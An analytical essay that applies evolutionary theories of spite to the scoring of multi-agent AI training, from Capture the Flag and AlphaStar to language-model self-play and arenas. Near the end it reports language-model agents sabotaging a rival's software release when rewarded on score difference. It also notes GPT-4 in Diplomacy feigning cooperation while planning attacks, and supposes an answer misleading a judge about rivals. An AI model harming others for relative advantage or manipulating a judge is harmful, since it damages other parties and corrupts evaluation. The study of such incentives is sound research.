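In *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)* (2013), Krupp disputes this way of classifying harm. He argues that biologists should classify an act by its immediate effects on the actor and the individuals it acts on, because those effects explain what the behavior is adapted to do. The effects of reduced competition, he says, are spread thinly over many others. By this standard, an oversized territory that reduces its owner's fertility is spiteful.

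In *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism*, Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter showed in 2006 that spite toward one group is always altruism toward another. In a population of constant size, effects on fitness sum to zero, so if the actor and the victim both lose, somebody else must gain. Krupp, who was responding partly to this paper, objects that total effects alone can't separate poisoning from feeding, since both leave some individuals better off and others worse off. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, for example, releases both molecules that gather iron for its neighbors and toxins that kill them, and the two traits evolve under different conditions.

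Patel and colleagues reply that total effects show why selection favors a trait. Selection favors selfish harm because the attacker has more offspring, and spite because the attacker's relatives benefit, so only spite requires kin discrimination. This distinction is more useful for predicting behavior because selfish harm and spite respond to different changes. Adding competitors weakens selfish harm, since the attacker gets a smaller share of what it frees up. Spite can persist in a large population if the attacker has enough relatives and the attack spares them.

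### Harm that spares relatives

Most supposed cases of animal spite have turned out to be selfish. Foster and colleagues list more than a dozen. Male bowerbirds wreck the structures that rivals build to attract mates, which leaves the rivals with fewer matings. Just before turning into pupae, the larvae of one group of mosquitoes kill all their neighbors without eating them. Hamilton suggested that this protects the killers from being eaten while they are helpless pupae.

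Foster and colleagues' best example of true spite is the red fire ant. Workers that carry a certain gene variant kill queens that lack it. The workers are sterile, so they lose no offspring, and the killing benefits queens that carry the variant. Biologists call this a green-beard effect, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them favor others who have them.

A green-beard gene can produce much stronger negative relatedness than a small population does. If carriers make up a fraction *p* of the population and attack only non-carriers, their relatedness to their victims is −*p*/(1 − *p*). That is −0.25 when a fifth of the population carries the gene and −4 when four-fifths do. Hamilton showed in 1971 that such an attack spreads when *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *h*), where *c* is the fitness the attacker loses and *h* is the fitness the victim loses. Hamilton's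 small population is the case of a single carrier among *N* individuals. Relatedness is then −1/(*N* − 1), and the attack spreads when *h* is greater than *c*(*N* − 1).

### The scale of competition

As in training, *N* is the number of individuals that compete for the same places, not the size of the whole species. In *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004), Gardner and West showed that local competition favors spite, although it can weaken or remove selection for altruism between relatives. When only neighbors compete for the places that an attack frees, the attacker or its relatives get a large share of them, whereas strangers take nearly all of them if the whole species can compete.

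Lehmann and colleagues model a case in which young animals can tell immigrants from individuals born in their own group and can attack the immigrants, though doing so lowers their own chance of survival. Selection favors these attacks when groups are small and few animals migrate. Group size and migration also determine whether the attacks are selfish or benefit the attacker mainly through its relatives.

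Male fig wasps fight over the females inside a single fig, and Patel and colleagues report that the fighting becomes sharply more intense as the number of males in the fig falls. They class this as extreme selfishness unless the males turn out to spare their relatives. The pattern fits the theory, but other differences between crowded and uncrowded figs could also explain it.

Experiments on bacteria can control which cells compete with each other. Some strains of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* make a toxin that kills other strains. Making it harms the producer, and cells may have to burst to release it, but the toxin gene is linked to a gene for immunity, so relatives survive. This linkage makes it a green-beard trait. *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Inglis, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) begins with a model of when toxin producers should spread in a population divided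 into patches. In one example, the toxin slows its producer's growth by 1% and its victims' growth by 10%, and two randomly chosen cells found each patch. If competition is entirely local, producers spread however rare they are. If it is entirely global, they spread only once they exceed 10% of the population. If a single cell founds each patch, producers never gain an advantage, because they never meet a victim.

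To test the model, Inglis and colleagues divided each experimental population into six tubes and started with equal numbers of producers and sensitive bacteria. One or two clones founded each tube. To create local competition, the researchers started the next round with the same number of colonies from each tube. For more global competition, they mixed the tubes first, so tubes with more growth contributed more. Producers did better under local competition and in tubes with two founding clones, as the model predicted. The experiment tests the scale of competition directly, but it can't test Hamilton's −1/(*N* − 1), because the toxin spared relatives and each tube started with at least a million cells, which makes that relatedness practically zero.

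*Spite versus cheats* (Inglis, Brown and Buckling, 2012) reports a later experiment that mixed toxin-producing bacteria with sensitive ones at seven starting frequencies, from 0.1% to 99.9% producers, and let them compete for 96 hours. Producers had the greatest advantage at intermediate frequencies. When they are rare, most of the resources they free go to others, and when they are common, they have few victims left. A mutant without the toxin gene showed no such peak, and its fitness declined slightly as it became more common. The producers' peak moved toward higher frequencies when the victims were strains that used the iron-gathering molecules without making their own.

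The researchers also infected caterpillars with these free-riding strains mixed with either producers or the mutant. Infections with producers reached lower total bacterial densities than those with the mutant. The toxin can therefore increase the producers' share of the population while shrinking the whole population.

### Selection within pairs

In the extreme case of local competition, each individual competes only with the one it has just met. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* studies the effect of this on the Hawk–Dove game, a standard model of fighting over a resource. In the simulations, the resource is worth 0.4. Two Doves share it, a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, and two Hawks fight, which does 0.6 of damage in total and leaves each with −0.1. Morgan and Steiglitz vary a weight between 0, where success depends on the population's average payoff, and 1, where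 it depends only on the payoff difference within each pair.

Populations of 1,000 settled at 667 Hawks with a weight of 0, at 815 with a weight of 0.1, and at 1,000 with weights of 0.2 and 0.4. Members of an all-Dove population would each earn 0.2 per contest, but a modest amount of pairwise selection can produce an all-Hawk population in which everyone loses 0.1 per contest.

These results translate into population sizes because Schaffer's test counts an opponent's payoff against a player with a weight of 1/(*N* − 1). A weight of 0.1 predicts the same share of Hawks as a population of 11 without pairwise selection, and a weight of 0.2 predicts the same share as a population of 6. Pairwise selection can make a population of 1,000 behave like one with only a few individuals.

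### Spite without small groups

Two more recent models produce harm that lowers the actor's own fitness, in groups too large for Hamilton's argument to explain it. Mullon, Peña and Lehmann (2024), in *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, simulate 169 patches with 50 individuals each. Individuals can give up some fitness to improve or poison their surroundings. The effects reach only later generations, so a poisoner dies before it could gain from the reduced competition itself.

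Poisoning still evolves when the poison travels much farther than the poisoner's descendants. In one simulation, 30% of offspring moved to another patch, on average about 1.5 patches away, while the poison moved about 8 patches at a time and so landed mostly on non-relatives. When offspring and the released substance both stay close to home, selection favors improving the surroundings instead. Mullon and colleagues call the poisoning indiscriminate because no individual recognizes its relatives. This is compatible with the view that spite has to fall mainly on non-relatives, because the poison travels far enough to miss most relatives.

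In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2021), spite spreads because agents learn whom to visit. In each round, each of 50 agents picks a partner, and both receive a payoff. Two social agents earn 1 each. A spiteful agent gives up *c* to take *b* from its partner, where *b* + *c* = 1. Agents return more often to partners with whom they have earned high payoffs, and occasionally copy an agent with a higher average payoff.

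All the agents learn to visit social agents and avoid spiteful ones. Spiteful agents therefore mostly meet social partners they have chosen, while social agents keep receiving spiteful visitors. If *b* is large enough relative to *c*, the spiteful agents end up with the higher average. In a simplified version of the model, a single spiteful agent can take over the population when 3*b* − *c* exceeds 2, so the harm must be more than 3 times the cost. If 50 agents met at random, Hamilton's threshold would require the harm to be more than 49 times the cost.

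This result depends on how agents measure success. When agents chose whom to copy based on total payoff instead of average payoff per meeting, spite quickly died out, because spiteful agents receive few visits and so play fewer games. A training system that lets agents choose opponents and ranks them by average score per game shares some features with the average-payoff model. Ranking by total score would favor agents that others want to play with.

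### What carries over to trained agents

The clearest prediction for trained agents is that self-damaging attacks on rivals become more common as fewer agents compete for the same places. To test this, a developer could keep the total number of agents fixed and divide them into selection pools of different sizes, with agents playing only others in their pool. If an attack lowers the attacker's score by 1 point and a rival's by 10, selection should favor it in pools of up to 10 agents and oppose it in pools of 12 or more. The evidence from wasps suggests that such an effect can be large, but it doesn't show how closely learning agents would follow the formula.

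The theory also predicts that copying can make harming others worthwhile in large populations. In population-based training, the worst agents copy the best, so after several rounds many agents may descend from one ancestor. In a population of 1,000, a lone agent loses relative score by firing the Cleanup beam, which takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. But under Hamilton's 1971 condition, a family of copies benefits from shooting outsiders once it makes up more than 1/51 of the population, or at least 20 agents here. With a family of 20, each shot lowers the family's average by 0.05 points and the outsiders' average by slightly more.

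This works only if the copies spare each other. If they shoot at random, the break-even population is 51 however many copies there are, because some of the shots hit other copies. Copies might recognize each other by a distinctive pattern of moves. They might not need to if, like the bacteria with their immunity gene, they all had a defense against an attack that works on everyone else. As with the bacteria, the advantage would disappear once only copies remained.

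The analogy has limits because training designers choose how agents are selected, whereas in nature scarce food and space force organisms to compete for places. The biological argument that selection favors harming others no longer applies if designers use a fixed pass mark or select among agents that never meet.

Gradient learning also differs from mutation. In the biological models, selection acts on small random variations over many generations, 20,000 in some of the simulations by Mullon and colleagues. In population-based training, gradient updates on the reward also change each agent directly between rounds of replacement. An absolute reward can therefore train an attack away before selection can favor it, and a relative reward can teach an attack without any selection between agents.

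Relatedness has no automatic effect on gradient learning either. In the simplest form of self-play, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Under Hamilton's rule, the copy's losses would count in full, so selection would oppose any attack that lowered the pair's combined score. But the usual training update for each side uses only that side's own reward and treats the other side as part of the environment. Two identical agents can therefore learn to harm each other, unless the developer includes the opponent's score in the reward.

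## How are agents scored in self-play, leagues and populations today?

In 2018, DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, a team game. Each agent's teammates and opponents were also its competitors for survival. Under Hamilton's threshold, selection in a population of that size favors an attack when the victim loses more than 29 times as much as the attacker. The Cleanup beam would exceed that threshold, since the victim loses 50 points for each point the attacker loses. But whether selection rewards such attacks also depends on how a system turns matches into fitness, which *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki et al., 2018) describes in unusual detail.

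### Capture the Flag step by step

Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. A player scores a capture by taking the flag from the other team's base and carrying it home while their own team's flag is there. Players can also tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and restart from their own base after a delay. The team with more captures wins.

To set up a match, the system picks one agent at random and then three more, favoring those with Elo ratings close to the first agent's. An agent that the first would beat 75% of the time is about a third as likely to be picked as an evenly matched one, and an agent it would beat 90% of the time is about an eighteenth as likely. The system then splits the four into teams at random, so teammates in one match may be opponents in the next.

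Agents learn in two loops. In the inner loop, each agent learns by reinforcement from 13 kinds of game event. Eight bring it a reward: capturing, picking up or returning a flag, a teammate doing any of these, and tagging an opponent who has a flag or one who doesn't. The other five bring a penalty: being tagged with or without a flag, and an opponent capturing, picking up or returning a flag. Each agent has its own weights for these events, which start at random sizes.

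The outer loop changes those weights. It periodically picks two agents from the population and uses their Elo ratings to estimate how often two copies of the first would beat two copies of the second. If the estimate is too low, the first agent copies the second's neural network, internal rewards and training settings. Each copied reward then has a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, and the agent must play 1,000 games before it can copy another agent again. Agents therefore learn from points between these updates, but the outer loop selects agents and their reward schemes by how often they are expected to win.

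In the preprint's wording, the losing agent copies the better one if an agent's estimated win probability is "less than 70%". Taken literally, that includes two equally good agents, each with a 50% chance. It would be more sensible for an agent to copy a rival that is expected to win at least 70% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 74 rating points per agent. Under that rule, an attack that raises an agent's win rate from 50% to 52% would rarely decide which agent copies the other.

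DeepMind's next system of this kind, described in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019), had a much tighter threshold. It trained 32 agents to play two-a-side soccer and let an agent copy another once its expected win rate against that agent fell below 47%, a gap of only 21 Elo points. But a single result between equally rated agents moves each rating by 0.05 points, so opening that gap usually takes hundreds of results.

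### Why winning alone taught nothing

Jaderberg and colleagues also trained an agent by self-play with a single reward at the end of each match: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In the training curves published with the final version of the work (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019, *Capture the Flag*), this agent learns nothing, and its rating stays near that of an agent that acts at random, about 500. The full system's rating approaches 1,600 and passes that of strong human players after about 180,000 games.

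An agent makes 4,500 decisions in a match, and the final result gives almost no information about which of them helped. When the researchers kept self-play but rewarded the agent with standard Quake points for events such as captures and tags instead of the final result, it learned but leveled off below strong human players. Training on the final result alone therefore failed because the reward arrived too rarely. The experiment doesn't show that rewarding wins is worse than rewarding points when both arrive equally often.

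Rewards that evolved through selection by wins alone also produced better agents than the standard points did, even on a task without opponents. The researchers tested their agents on a version of the game in which two copies of an agent collect flags together. Agents from a population trained on the standard points averaged 14 flags per match. Agents with the same network design but evolved rewards averaged 23, and adding a network that works on two timescales raised this to 37.

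A high rating within a population doesn't mean an agent is hard to beat. Two professional game testers played the finished agents on one complex map, worked out the agents' preferred routes and were beating them consistently after six hours. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of matches, even after twelve hours of practice.

### Was tagging rewarded by the game or by the ranking?

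The standard Quake points reward tagging, with 2 points for tagging an opponent who has the flag and 1 for tagging one who doesn't. The internal rewards for both kinds of tag also start out positive. Evolution only multiplies them by 0.8 or 1.2, so it can make them larger or smaller but can't turn them into penalties.

The ranking favored agents that put more weight on stopping the other team. Early in training, the agents gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for an opponent's capture both doubled.

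Tagging helps a team win, so this isn't evidence of spite. Tagging would often be worthwhile even if only a team's own captures counted, because a team can't score while an opponent is holding its flag, and tagging that opponent is the first step to getting it back. A tag made when the match is already decided is a better candidate for needless harm. It doesn't improve the agent's ranking, which ignores the margin of victory, but the inner loop still rewards it. Selection would remove the habit only if it made the agent win fewer matches.

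There is no sign that the agents tagged excessively. In a later test, the researchers delayed the agents' reactions by about a quarter of a second to make them comparable to human reaction times. These agents tagged about as often as the human players but captured, picked up and recovered flags more often.

### Could undermining a teammate ever pay?

An agent's teammate also competes with it for a place in the population, so in principle an agent might benefit from making its teammate look bad. The rating system prevents this by treating a team's strength as the sum of its members' ratings, so a loss counts equally against both members.

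Suppose an agent deliberately loses a match to hurt its teammate's rating, and the loss lowers both their ratings by 1 point and raises each opponent's by 1. Two of the other 29 agents gain a point and one loses a point, so their average rating rises by 1/29. The saboteur's rating relative to that average falls by about 1.03 points. It loses ground to every agent except its teammate, and the gap between those two stays the same, so sabotage wouldn't help even if the teammate were its only close rival.

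Ranking agents by individual points is less safe. Under the standard Quake scheme, a player gets 1 point for picking up the flag and 6 for capturing it, but only 5 if its teammate does both. A player could therefore earn 2 more points by leaving a teammate undefended, waiting for it to drop the flag and finishing the run itself. If DeepMind had ranked agents by these points, selection could have favored this behavior, even at some risk to the team. Because DeepMind ranked them by team wins, selection worked against any internal rewards that led agents to compete against their teammates.

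The agents' behavior fits this. They learned to follow their teammates about midway through training, then mostly stopped as they found ways to divide the work. In a survey, human participants rated the agents more collaborative than other humans. This doesn't rule out occasional sabotage, but the scoring gave agents no advantage for it.

The same reasoning applies to Hamilton's threshold. In a match that one side wins and the other loses, an agent can't lower its opponents' results without raising its own. It could lose on purpose to hurt its teammate, but it would suffer the same loss. An agent can't give up 1 rating point to take 50 from a rival, so the small population does little harm here.

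The soccer system is similar, but Liu and colleagues also turned off physical contact between players, which made fouls impossible, and ended each match at the first goal, so every win was by one goal. Selection was again based on wins, and over training the agents' internal rewards shifted from short-term individual rewards toward the result of the match.

Liu and colleagues also point out a weakness of Elo as a measure of fitness. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always chooses rock can get a high rating if many others choose scissors. Three of their own evaluation teams formed a similar cycle. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B 71.1% against C, and C 65.3% against A. Which team ranks first can therefore depend on how many copies of each are in the pool. An agent might benefit from a population full of opponents it can beat, even if it doesn't weaken any of them.

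### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, compares agents mainly to choose their opponents. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reward an agent with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The Capture the Flag agent learned nothing from nearly the same reward, but AlphaStar's agents began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games. They also got rewards for following human strategies and penalties for moving too far from human play. In a smaller test setup, the version with all of this human data reached an Elo rating of 1,540, compared with 149 for a version with none.

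The league trains twelve agents at a time, four for each of the game's three races. It regularly saves frozen copies of them as additional opponents, and over 44 days it created almost 900 players. The agents have three roles:

- **Main agents** are the ones meant to become strong all-round players. They play 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against past players from the whole league, and the rest mainly against past opponents that still beat them.
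- **Main exploiters** look for weaknesses in the current main agents. Once one of them beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league saves a copy and resets the exploiter to its starting point.
- **League exploiters** look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat. The league saves a copy when one of them beats every player more than 70% of the time, or after a time limit, and then resets it with a probability of 25%.

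Among past opponents, a main agent plays most often against those it struggles to beat. If *x* is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, that opponent's selection weight is (1 − *x*) raised to some power. With a power of 2, the weight is 0.64 for an opponent the agent beats 20% of the time, 0.25 for one it beats half the time, and 0.01 for one it beats 90% of the time. An opponent it always beats is never chosen. This weighting pushes the agent to fix its worst matchups, whereas training against all past players equally would let it neglect a rare strategy that defeats it.

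Adding exploiters made the main agents stronger. In the smaller setup, main agents trained on their own reached a rating of 1,540. Their rating rose to 1,693 with main exploiters and to 1,824 with both main and league exploiters. The final system ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

No AlphaStar agent copies a better one or is replaced by one. A main agent never resets, and an exploiter resets to its own starting point, often because it has succeeded. Lowering another agent's standing therefore doesn't help an agent survive. The pressure to defeat opponents comes from the reward for each match, and it would be the same under an absolute score because StarCraft II is a two-player game with one winner.

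The same league could reward harm in a general-sum game, such as the one that A led 10–8. An exploiter in B's place would learn to attack if rewarded for winning, but not if rewarded for its own points. The league would then save a copy of the attacker and train other agents to withstand its attacks or to attack first.

### From raw scores to XLand's percentiles

In the original population-based training of 2017, agents copy higher-ranked agents but never play each other. Capture the Flag used the same copying, and its agents did play each other. DeepMind's later XLand kept both the copying and the play between agents, but measured success differently.

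Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, train agents in a huge range of simulated games for up to three players. Each player has a goal, such as holding a purple sphere or staying out of another player's sight, and earns 1 point for each time step in which its goal is met. Each player sees only its own goal. The games range from fully competitive to fully cooperative, with many in between.

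A raw average would be misleading here because some tasks allow far more points than others. Stooke and colleagues therefore normalize the scores and track each agent's percentiles across tasks, not its percentile among agents. An agent's 10th percentile is the normalized score it exceeds on about 90% of tasks, so raising it requires doing better on the agent's weakest tasks, however high its scores are on the others.

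Normalizing scores by percentile reintroduces comparison between agents. The percentiles change with each generation as performance improves, so the same behavior can count for less. This rewards harming others only if an agent can lower the percentiles by making others score badly. Agents also train against opponents from earlier generations, and harming an opponent whose place is no longer at stake doesn't help an agent survive.

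In XLand, some players can harm another player while losing little themselves. They have a gadget that removes another player for 3 seconds and returns it to its starting position. A game lasts 900 steps over two minutes, so a player whose goal was being met would lose about 22 points, and more if it had far to walk back. If the attacker spent one second on the tag, it would lose 7.5 points. With score difference as the objective, the attack would bring a net gain of 15 in a two-player game and 3.75 in a three-player game. With the attacker's own points as the objective, it would be worthwhile only if the other player was in the way.

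XLand's trained agents tag players who are holding an object related to the agents' own goal, whatever those players intend to do with it. This can increase an agent's absolute reward, just as agents in Gathering got more apples by removing a rival. In XLand's competitive games, maximizing absolute reward is the same as maximizing relative reward. In hide-and-seek, for example, the seeker earns a point when it sees the hider and the hider earns one when it is out of sight, so each can gain only at the other's expense.

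### Scoring language models

Language-model training often compares answers with one another during the update that follows each batch. DeepSeek-R1's training, for example, compared answers in groups of 16, and the answers in a group couldn't affect one another.

In self-play, as in MARSHAL, rivals interact again, and their incentives then depend heavily on which rewards the developer averages and subtracts. In a game where a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the average over both sides is always zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. In the earlier example of 16 general-sum games, though, subtracting a shared average made a single firing of the Cleanup beam worth about +0.6 to the shooter.

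Averaging each side separately reverses this. If the system compares first players only with first players, the shooter's loss of 1 point lowers its group's average by 1/16, and the opponent's loss of 50 affects only the other group. The shot is then worth −1 + 1/16, or about −0.94. Both versions train the same model on the same games with the same rewards, but only averaging the two sides together favors the attack.

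Some tasks, such as writing a clear explanation, have no score that a program can calculate. A developer can instead ask a person or another model which of two answers is better. One common way to turn these judgments into a reward is to train a reward model on many such comparisons, then use it to score each new answer separately. An answer's score then doesn't depend on the model's other answers, even though the scoring standard was learned from comparisons.

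The other way is to hold a tournament among the new answers and reward each for the share of comparisons it wins. With eight answers and one comparison per pair, each answer has seven rivals, and the average share is always one half. If all eight improve equally, their rewards stay the same. An answer that could make one rival worse would win at most one more of its seven comparisons, raising its reward by about 0.14. But an answer can't affect its rivals if the model writes each one independently.

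If a judge reads two answers side by side, an agent could lower its rival's result without improving its own answer. For example, it could add a sentence warning that competing answers to this question are usually wrong, which would work if the judge believed it. Scoring each answer separately would remove the reward for this tactic, though an answer could still flatter the judge or mislead it about the answer's quality.

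Debate makes such attacks easier, because each agent can read and respond to what the others write. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, agents can undermine the arguments of the agents they compete with. An attack is harmful when it persuades the judge without being right. A lower score for the opponent isn't by itself a sign of harm, because pointing out a real mistake can also lower the score and is useful to everyone.

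### Arena ratings and program search

In an arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes are used to compute a rating such as Elo. This rating serves as a fitness score when a developer tests several versions of a model and keeps the one rated highest. A version can move up only by winning more votes, because it has no access to the other model's answer when it responds to a user. It therefore can't harm a close rival, although doing so would help most in this kind of contest, where versions compete for a single place.

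Such selection can also be very noisy. A model that leads another by 10 Elo points is expected to win 51.4% of their comparisons. An edge that small is twice its standard error only after nearly 5,000 votes between the two models. With fewer votes, a developer who picks from many versions will often pick the luckiest. The rating can also change with the mix of opponents, a weakness that Liu and colleagues describe.

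When agents trade, negotiate or play against each other in an arena, unlike when their chat answers are rated, each agent's actions affect the results of those it is ranked against, as in Oesterheld's Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. The rating formula may be the same, but an agent can raise its rank by attacking a close rival if the attack barely lowers its own score.

Evolutionary program search avoids most of this by using a fixed test. A language model proposes changes to a program, and the system runs each new version and measures its performance, such as how fast it solves a set of problems. The best versions become the starting point for further changes. Only a limited number of programs are kept, but if each runs alone, its score depends only on its own code. A program could still harm its rivals by slowing them down on a shared machine or by altering their files, if it had access to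 them. Otherwise, the easier way to cheat is to exploit a flaw in the test.

The separate runs and the fixed test together provide the protection. If the programs played each other and the system kept those with the most wins, program search would have the same structure as Capture the Flag. Gallego's setup avoids this by scoring each program on the average reward of all the agents in the game.

The table shows these differences. "Cheap harm" means an action that takes more from a rival than from the agent itself and improves the agent's result under the scoring rule.

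| System | Where comparison enters | Are agents ranked against those they affect? | Rivals that matter | Is cheap harm possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | Elo guides matchmaking; estimated win probability decides copying | Yes | 29, compared one at a time | Not in the ranking; harming a teammate harms both equally |
| Two-a-side soccer | Elo decides copying | Yes | 31, compared one at a time | Not in the ranking; players also can't make contact |
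| AlphaStar's league | Win rates guide the choice of opponents and when to save exploiters | Yes, but agents don't replace each other | One per match | No, because each match is zero-sum |
| Original population-based training | Raw scores decide copying | No | 9 to 79 | No, because agents train separately |
| XLand | Each generation updates the normalized percentiles | Only indirectly, through the moving standard | One or two per game | Tagging is cheap, but the reward counts only the agent's own goal |
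| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training | The update subtracts the group's average reward | No | 15 other answers | Only if attempts share files or machines |
| Language-model self-play with a shared average | The update subtracts an average over both sides | Yes | One per two-player game | Yes, in general-sum games |
| Tournament between answers | The reward is the share of comparisons won | Only if an answer can influence how the judge sees its rivals | Seven in the example | Yes, if the judge can be swayed against a rival |
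| Selection by arena rating | The developer keeps the highest-rated version | No for separate chat answers; yes for agents that interact | The other versions and the models they face | Only if agents interact |
| Program search with a fixed test | Test scores decide which programs survive | No | All programs competing for places | Only if programs share files or machines |

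## What happens when the same task is scored differently?

AlphaStar and XLand differ in their games, networks and opponents as well as in their scoring, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of scoring. A better test keeps the task the same and changes the reward. Few researchers have done this, and most of them changed something else too.

### One negotiation, three rewards

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained a language model on a bargaining game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each has private point values for the items, and neither can earn more than 10 points. After exchanging messages, each player privately submits a list of the items it will take. If the two lists add up to exactly the items available, each player gets the value of its items; otherwise both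 get nothing.

A player's reward is its own score plus λ times the other player's score. With λ at 0, that is the player's absolute score. With λ at 1, it is the sum of both scores, which makes it a welfare objective. With λ at −1, it is the score difference. A deal worth 6 points to A and 8 to B looks very different under the three:

| Reward | A's reward from the deal | B's reward from the deal | Either player's reward without a deal |
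|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (λ = 0) | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Sum (λ = 1) | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Score difference (λ = −1) | −2 | +2 | 0 |

If players are scored on the difference between their points, A should refuse, giving up 6 points to deny B 8. Any player who would end up with fewer points than the other has the same reason to refuse, so two competent players would agree only to an even split.

In each round of training, two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games against each other. Liao and colleagues kept the transcripts of players whose reward was above that round's average, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. They also collected 1,175 games that online workers played against the models trained on own score and on the sum.

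| | Own score: before → after | Sum: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward in self-play | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| Average reward with humans | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Self-play games ending in a deal | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Games with humans ending in a deal | 13.3% → 76.5% | 32.7% → 64.0% |

The two columns of rewards are on different scales because the sum counts both players' points. Two copies trained on their own scores earned 5.8 each, or 11.6 together, while two copies trained on the sum earned 12.1 together. In this game, rewarding the model for its partner's points as well as its own raised the pair's total by only about 4%.

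One reason may be that the model was mostly learning to finish the game. Under the own-score reward, its scores in games with humans rose in later rounds of training, but the trend disappeared when Liao and colleagues excluded games without a deal. The own-score reward also did not teach the model to lie. The share of messages that misstated its values, proposed impossible splits or contradicted an earlier agreement fell from 27% to 6%, similar to the fall from 24% to 4% under the summed reward.

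Training on the score difference gave a worse result. The two players' rewards always add up to zero, so their average can't measure progress. The researchers instead played each round's model against GPT-4 in 100 games. The model reached more and more deals with its own copy but did not improve against GPT-4. About 95% of preliminary games with humans ended without a deal.

These failures look like the model walking away from deals, as the reward encourages, but Liao and colleagues trace them to the model having learned to list the items that the other player should get. Suppose there are 3 books, 2 hats and 1 ball, and the players agree that A takes 2 books and the ball. If both players list the other's share, the two lists still account for every item. If A does this with a human who follows the rules and lists their own share, both lists contain 1 book and 2 hats, and the deal fails.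 The failures are therefore poor evidence that the reward taught the model to harm its opponent.

The strictly competitive run also used a different filter. Few games produced a positive reward, so the researchers kept zero-reward games too if they ended in a deal. They didn't try that filter with the other rewards, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. Scarce reward is itself one reason models can fail to learn from strict competition. GPT-3.5 was also weak at the game before training. It initially reached a deal in 6.8% of games, or about 34 in 500, while untrained GPT-4 already averaged 4.3 under the own-score reward and 8.8 under the sum. Current models are far stronger than either and might learn something quite different from the same three rewards.

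### Own result or margin of victory

*Permitted but Unauthorized* provides a cleaner contrast and includes a harmful act that can be counted separately, although it prompts language models rather than training them. Two agents each prepare a software release on shared machines, and an agent scores 100 if its release succeeds. In one condition, an agent's reward depends only on its own result. In the other, the reward is 50 plus half the difference between the two scores.

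An agent can interfere with the other's release, which reduces the other's score from 100 to 0. If the agent is going to score 0 anyway, interfering does not change its reward under the own-result objective, but raises it from 0 to 50 under the score-difference objective.

The table gives the number of episodes with interference, out of 52 in each condition. Every prompt listed the harmful action among the agent's options, and half also described what the action would do.

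| Model | Own result, effect not stated | Score difference, effect not stated | Own result, effect stated | Score difference, effect stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 20 | 3 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 48 |

Changing the reward increased interference in every row, but by very different amounts. When the prompt didn't state the effect, only Claude Sonnet 4.5's increase was statistically clear. When the prompt didn't list the action, no agent used it under either reward, though it was still available as a tool.

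The agents' written reasoning supports the link to the reward. When the reward was the score difference, agents mentioned the reward formula or their relative standing in their reasoning for 341 of 383 acts of interference. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, recognized the opportunity to interfere but did not do so in any of 100 episodes, spread over several small tests. They mostly gave harm or unfairness as their reason, though Opus may have refrained partly because it suspected it was being tested.

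The agent that started behind harmed the other in response to a relative reward, but the experiment can't show that it gave up anything to do so, because that agent never finished its own release in any of 1,247 episodes. An agent with a good chance of finishing might have been less willing to spend time interfering with the other's release.

### Diplomacy without a winner

The board game Diplomacy normally rewards conquest. Seven players, each running a European power, move armies and fleets to capture supply centers, the territories that support military units. The first to hold 18 wins, and since there is only one winner, cooperation among some players comes at the expense of the others. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) change three rules:

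- Each winter, a player earns welfare points equal to its supply centers minus its military units.
- The game ends after a fixed number of years.
- Each player tries to maximize its own welfare points, and nobody wins.

Despite the name, this is an absolute objective, not a welfare objective, because a player gains nothing from the others' points. The new rules also give players something to cooperate over, because disbanding an army now earns a point every year, whereas in the standard game it only weakens the player. The two versions therefore differ in what players can achieve as well as in scoring.

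Mukobi and colleagues prove that mutual disarmament can be a Nash equilibrium on a simplified map with at least six players. Each player takes one neutral center next to its home, and all players disband their units in an agreed year. If anyone breaks the agreement, the others seize that player's centers. An earlier agreed year is better for everyone. The agreement fails only if the players disarm with exactly two years left, because a cheater then has time to take undefended centers and the others don't have time to punish them.

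To compare the two games, the researchers gave language models the rules, the state of the board and recent messages, and asked for messages and moves. These agents captured supply centers from each other much less often in Welfare Diplomacy than in the standard game. Their written reasoning also differed. In the standard game, GPT-4 playing England decided to "play along with Germany for now" while preparing a possible attack, and other GPT-4 players described invasions as defensive. In the five Welfare Diplomacy games the researchers examined closely, GPT-4 players did not consider attacking anyone. But even GPT-4's standard games were peaceful compared with human games.

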